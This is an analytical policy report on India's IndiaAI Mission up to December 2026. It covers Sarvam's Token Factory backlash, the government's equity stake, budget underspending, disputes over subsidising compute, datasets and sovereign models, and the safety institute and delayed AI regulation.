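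A week before the Chariot launch, Sarvam had begun selling access to its competitors' models. Its new service, Token Factory, runs Sarvam 105B alongside Google's Gemma and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all on GPUs in India (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) called Sarvam the "poster child" of India's push for its own AI services, and many people online objected to the new service. Sarvam clearly expects some customers to want models other than its own, though that doesn't prove its model is weak, since customers like a choice.

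Critics also asked whether public money had paid for the service. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that Token Factory runs on privately procured GPUs, and that the subsidy for training the 105-billion model had gone to the GPU providers, not to Sarvam, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government also denied any misuse. The distinction between training and commercial services seems fair, although free or cheap training does leave a company more of its own money for other things. And Vaishnaw himself had promised in January 2025 that DeepSeek would be hosted on Indian servers.

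### The government's stake in Sarvam

Outlook Business quoted a person familiar with the scheme as saying that the government pays the full cost of compute for foundation models. But it reported Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore, which is exactly 40% of the bill. The government's stake in Sarvam may explain the difference.

In June 2026 the government expected to receive 1–2% of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cited The Economic Times. The government had provided subsidised compute rather than cash, and in return Sarvam had issued it compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. The conversion was due during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. An official said the state had to get something of value in return for the mission's support.

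At that valuation the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Sarvam's compute cost about $29 million in total at mid-2025 exchange rates, and the 40% subsidy covered less than $12 million of that. Debentures for the subsidy alone would convert into less than 1% of the company, unless they carried a discount, while debentures for the other 60% would convert into slightly more than 1%. So the government may have given Sarvam 40% of the cost outright and taken shares in exchange for the rest. That would be a reasonable bargain for taxpayers, who would recover some of the money if Sarvam succeeded. But a 1–2% stake would give the state little say over what Sarvam does with its models.

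### Spending against budget

| Financial year | Budget estimate, ₹ crore | Revised estimate, ₹ crore | Actual, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

To use up its revised allocation for 2025–26, MeitY would have had to spend ₹543 crore between January and March, the last three months of the financial year. That was more than twice what it had spent in the first nine. It asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and received ₹1,000 crore.

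The ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it had spent the early phase setting up institutions, consulting stakeholders and writing guidelines, and that work had "accelerated in recent months". This account is believable for 2024–25, when the GPU auction was still under way. It is less convincing for 2025–26, because the ministry set that year's ₹2,000 crore budget knowing that these tasks lay ahead.

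The design of the compute scheme explains part of the shortfall. At the average L1 price, the government pays about ₹46 for each subsidised hour, so the 93.18 lakh hours for 237 projects would cost it about ₹43 crore, less than 1% of the compute budget. The full budget could subsidise continuous use of all 38,231 GPUs for about three years. Some of the underspending is good news, because low bids made each hour cheap. The rest came from machines that arrived late or that nobody rented.

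Other parts of the mission were slow too. By July 2026 it had awarded 686 fellowships, against a target of supporting 13,500 students, though its skills programme has eight years of funding. It had opened 27 of a planned 570 AI labs and was working on 188 more. The applications programme was further along, with 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use in public institutions. More than 26.5 lakh people had completed the YUVA AI for All course. The government had also approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states, with 22 under way by August. The 58 centres are almost three times the number of ICTAIs that NITI Aayog had asked for in 2019, so something like the old network of centres has returned.

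The committee was critical, although its chairman, Nishikant Dubey, belongs to the governing BJP. It noted that the ministry had spent only 32% of its revised allocation for 2025–26 and had "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model". It also listed the high cost of hardware, delays in global supply chains, and the power and water that data centres consume. It recommended that the ministry consult academics, environmentalists, budget experts and other stakeholders, although the ministry had just given consultation as one reason for the delay.

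The committee also complained that MeitY had failed to persuade the finance ministry to give it enough money (ThePrint, *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives*, 2026). This gets the order of events wrong for the AI mission, because the finance ministry cut its allocation after MeitY had spent little in the first half of the year. Even the reduced allocation was more than three times what the mission had spent by December.

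If MeitY spent all of its revised allocation for 2025–26 and its full budget for 2026–27, total spending would reach about ₹1,819 crore after three years, or 18% of the outlay the Cabinet approved. MeitY would then have to spend more than ₹8,500 crore in the last two years to use the full amount.

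## The disputes over compute, Indian models and safety, 2025 to December 2026

Because most of the mission's money was still unspent, its critics had something practical to argue about: what the rest should buy.

### Compute or data

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev, a physicist who writes a newspaper column on AI, argues that the mission subsidises the one input that is getting cheaper anyway. He applies a standard test for subsidies, which is whether the same thing would happen without public money. Companies all over the world compete to make computing cheaper and will continue whether or not India pays them, so he thinks a GPU subsidy mostly brings cheap computing to India a few years sooner.

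Sahdev argued that data in Indian languages is becoming scarcer. AI-written text is filling the web, and models trained on it lose rare words and regional usage first. Much Indian knowledge exists only in the speech of old people and is lost when they die, while stricter privacy rules make it more expensive to collect what remains. He wants the government to pay for recordings in languages with no written corpus and to digitise the archives it already owns, such as court records, farm-advice notes and All India Radio's tapes.

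For the budget, Sahdev relied on an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Reddy found that compute gets more than 40% of the mission's money and that the other parts did not seem to be getting much attention. The figure is right, and compute gets about 23 times as much as datasets. But budget shares partly reflect prices, and recording people is much cheaper than running GPUs. If recording and transcribing an hour of speech costs ₹5,000, the datasets budget of about ₹200 crore would pay for 400,000 hours, or about 18,000 hours in each of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. So the bigger problem may be how the mission uses its data money. Its platform, AIKosh, pools public and anonymised datasets, but Sahdev argues that somebody has to make new ones.

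His claim about compute needs more qualification. Better chips and software make a fixed level of AI ability cheaper to reach every year, but the rent of a GPU need not fall as fast. The average lowest bid in the mission's auctions was about ₹115 an hour in October 2026, almost exactly what officials had quoted after the first bids in January 2025. This is weak evidence about the wider market, since the auctions fix prices and the mix of chips changed. Still, a startup that had waited those 21 months would have saved little on the scheme's average price. Waiting is also a problem for a company trying to match the best foreign models, because the compute it needs keeps growing, and the model it could build more cheaply later would by then be out of date.

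Sahdev also described India as buying a perishable good, since a GPU is outdated within a few years. That was mostly wrong when he wrote it in August 2026, because private companies owned nearly all the GPUs and bore the loss as they aged. It became more accurate in October, when the government agreed to pay for five years of use. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that the government would also take 3,000 of the next 10,000 GPUs for itself. If the contract price were fixed and market rents fell by 20% a year, the government would be paying almost two and a half times the market rate by the fifth year.

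The strongest objection to Sahdev's argument is that researchers and startups cannot wait for prices to fall. He accepts this, and asks only that further spending go to data. But researchers and ordinary startups receive very little of the compute subsidy. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan criticise the scheme using figures from ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals made up to 8 October 2026.

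| Recipient | Subsidy committed, ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of foundation models (16 approvals) | 1,058 | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | about 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10 | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about 47 | 3.7% |

Some researchers received as little as ₹18, but the group's total of ₹10 crore would support about 2.2 million GPU-hours at the usual 40% subsidy, or 250 GPUs running for a year. The model builders probably did not crowd researchers out, since an official complained the same month that too few people were using the GPUs. A likelier obstacle is the 60% of the price that most users must pay themselves, and Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also asked how the eligibility rules were working. The subsidy has so far gone mainly to a handful of companies, although officials defend it as a way to widen access.

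Das and Aryan reported in *Push for more AI funds* (2025) that AI infrastructure providers and technology startups wanted the mission's outlay doubled to subsidise more GPUs and bring in more model developers. An industry source said the government was willing, but a senior official said it had received no such proposal and was not considering one. The request was poor evidence of a shortage, because it came partly from companies that would be paid to supply the GPUs, and the mission had spent only ₹19 crore in its first financial year.

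The government may nevertheless be going further than industry asked. In September 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that K. B. S. Sidhu had demanded a fair share for Punjab of the central government's ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. The fund is nearly twice the outlay of the whole IndiaAI Mission. Sidhu wanted Punjab's share to go towards farming, water management and models in Punjabi, which are closer to the priorities of 2018 than frontier AI and compute are.

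### Building models or applying them

Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and led the creation of India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, has argued that India should become the world's "use-case capital" for AI. In 2024 he said that India should leave building the largest language models to Silicon Valley and use those models to make small models and services for Indian users. He supported spending on compute, which applications also need, but saw little point in building another large model. NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy made much the same argument about the advantage of being a late mover.

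Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned that dependence on foreign AI would lead to "technological colonisation". His company gains from policies that reduce this dependence, but in June 2026 Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that a recent US government restriction on access to advanced AI had made his warning more credible.

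GPUs already in an Indian data centre keep working after the rules change. But most customers use the leading American models over the internet, on servers the developer controls, and a government can order the developer to cut off their access. A hospital or bank that had built its software around such a model would have to replace it at short notice.

That is a good reason for India to keep capable models on its own servers, but it does not show that India must train them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can easily take back a copy. But a foreign developer may stop publishing new versions, or may have introduced flaws during training that users cannot detect. Training models at home also gives Indian engineers the skills to replace or repair them. This seems the strongest argument for sovereign models, and it depends less on whether any one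 Indian model beats its foreign rivals.

Others defend Indian models on commercial grounds. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Sarvam, said India cannot simply copy foreign products and must build and serve AI locally. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his view in *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), along with Sarvam's plan to launch a trillion-parameter model within six months. Mohapatra pointed to India's many languages and its users' reluctance to pay much, with OpenAI charging less than $5 a month there. The languages are a reason for special training, but the low prices could equally favour Nilekani's approach, because a company that downloads a free model avoids the cost of training one.

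#### Foreign chips and chosen companies

India's sovereign models still run on foreign chips, so an American rule on GPU exports could stop the country from expanding or replacing its machines. It could keep using its existing hardware for a few years. Raghavan has said that real sovereignty is not just about building models.

The government has responded to this objection with a programme whose outlay is about 12 times that of the IndiaAI Mission. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved ₹1,27,500 crore for Semicon 2.0, the second phase of India's semiconductor programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Cabinet Approves ₹2.19 Lakh Crore Projects Including Semicon 2.0 And Mobile Scheme*. Semicon 2.0 offers chip designers subsidies of up to 50%, and Vaishnaw hopes India can become self-sufficient in chips in about six years. In October he said that home-grown GPUs were in sight "at least for the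 inference bit", meaning chips that run finished models. Training is more demanding, so even if this works, Indian developers will probably keep training their models on imported hardware.

After Sarvam decided in November 2026 to sell access to Chinese open-weight models, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blamed government policy more than the company. They called support for foundation models a legitimate priority, but objected to committees choosing a few companies and giving them most of the subsidised compute while India lacks the other businesses an AI industry needs, such as suppliers of data, chips, software libraries and security products. They wanted many more experiments, with room for companies to fail and try again.

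There is a technical argument for choosing a few large recipients. A developer cannot train a large model on a few dozen GPUs, so spreading 4,096 H100s over a hundred startups would produce only small projects. But this justifies concentrating compute only for the models that need it, and doesn't explain why researchers received such a tiny share when there was spare capacity.

Officials have described the chosen companies' models inconsistently, which makes it hard to judge how well the companies have done. The Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (February 2026) said that many Indian models had tested better than leading international systems on several measures. In November 2026 an official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a test, and 80% of "capacity" has no agreed meaning. Both statements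 could be true if the first concerned narrow tasks such as Indian speech, but a buyer would need the scores to judge the models.

#### The renewed stress on applications

Vaishnaw outlined a second phase of the mission at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. telecomlive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) listed its priorities as research, wider adoption and AI for small businesses, with a "UPI-style playbook". Banks and private companies build their own apps on UPI, so the state would presumably provide common AI tools in the same way.

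At the same summit he promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", which would have raised the total to more than 58,000. In October Business Standard still put the number at just over 38,000. Mission 2.0, the second phase, has priorities but will have no budget until the Cabinet approves it, which does not appear to have happened by early December 2026.

On 6 November Vaishnaw said that the government was "very focused on making India the application capital of the world". Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported that he had farming, health and education particularly in mind, three of the five sectors that NITI Aayog chose in 2018. The phrase closely resembles Nilekani's, but it is weak evidence of a new policy. Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026) reported that he was answering a question about the worldwide fall in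 AI stocks, and a minister would naturally stress applications when investors are worried about the companies that build models.

Three days later, officials described a plan to create demand for Indian models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might tell critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The government had already asked the defence sector, which is developing language models cut off from outside networks, to find uses for the models built under the mission. Several chosen companies, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, were still working on models for release over the next 12 to 15 months.

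The two announcements are compatible, because India could use whatever model works best in a farming app and insist on its own in a missile laboratory. A preference limited to sensitive work would address Raghavan's fear and cost much less than trying to replace foreign models everywhere. The danger is that officials will define "critical" broadly, and hospitals or tax offices will have to use a worse product because it is Indian. Before any ban took effect, departments would need independent tests of how much worse it was.

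NITI Aayog kept publishing reports on AI adoption. *AI for Viksit Bharat*, published in September 2025, estimated that faster use of AI across industry could add $500–600 billion to the economy by 2035. It paid special attention to banking and manufacturing, where NITI Aayog had expected in 2018 that companies would adopt AI without much help. *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, published in October, was closer to the 2018 strategy. It proposed a national mission to bring AI tools to India's 490 million informal workers, such as carpenters, farm labourers and home-care staff. Neither report put NITI Aayog in charge of a large programme, and MeitY still controlled the funding.

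### Safety and the postponed rules

The mission's Safe and Trusted AI component receives 0.2% of the budget. That percentage alone is a poor measure of safety work, because compute costs much more than rules, and ministries and regulators do safety work that the mission does not pay for. Safety's share would also rise if MeitY halved the compute budget, though this would not make anyone safer.

India can't do much original testing of advanced models with the component's ₹20.46 crore, which has to last five years. At the auction price, the whole sum would rent about 170 H100s for one year, with nothing left for salaries. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, about 50 times as much.

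Vaishnaw announced an Indian AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the same day that MeitY called for proposals for Indian models. The institute is a network, with a central hub and partner institutions that do much of the research. It can study risks and develop tests, but it has no legal power to inspect a company's model or stop its release.

MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025, relied mainly on voluntary measures. Their seven principles included "innovation over restraint", and they recommended a national database of AI incidents. They also listed loss of control as a risk. Neither NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy nor the first part of its 2021 papers had discussed loss of control. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws and each industry's regulators could handle the risks, and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage,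 according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

There were sensible reasons for that position. Fraud committed with a deepfake is already illegal, and a bank regulator knows more about lending software than a new AI agency would. Indian models also trail the best foreign ones, so dangerous abilities will probably appear abroad first. But the government relied on a data protection law that was barely in operation. Parliament passed it in 2023, and the rules published in November 2025 phased in its main duties over 18 months. Existing law also mostly deals with harm after it happens, and does not generally require powerful models to be tested before release.

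By the following summer the government was changing its mind about whether India needed a new AI law. On 3 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that new rules under existing laws had dealt with early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "we may need to make a new law" as threats evolved. Krishnan gave no timetable, according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

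On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that the paper would concentrate on safety and deepfakes, with attention to retraining workers. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical measures, and he expected industry to do most of the regulating. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, though EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed his position. He also called on the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

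Some of the government's plans do not need a new law. Earlier in 2026, MeitY had set up an inter-ministerial body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, to coordinate policy. Vaishnaw said in October that only companies on an approved list would be able to bid for AI projects from central and state departments. This resembles NITI Aayog's 2021 proposal to impose responsible practices through government purchasing. The list's value for safety depends on the conditions for joining it. If these are easy for large firms to meet and hard for small ones, the list will add to the concentration that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan criticised.

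They also described a risk that a purchasing list could address. They wrote that criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and responses stolen from companies that run AI models for others, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. The text can include passwords for software systems and the network addresses of banks' core computers. India has no mature security standard for these companies. The problem affects both Indian and foreign models, so hosting a model in India does not by itself protect its users.

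The consultation paper missed its deadline. About a month later, on 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had blamed the delay on recent advances in AI, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The reason is believable, since a paper centred on deepfakes would look dated if models could help break into encrypted systems. But advanced models will keep changing, and many useful rules do not depend on what the latest one can do. MeitY could seek comment now on a duty to report serious incidents, for instance, or to let the Safety Institute test a model before a ministry adopts it.
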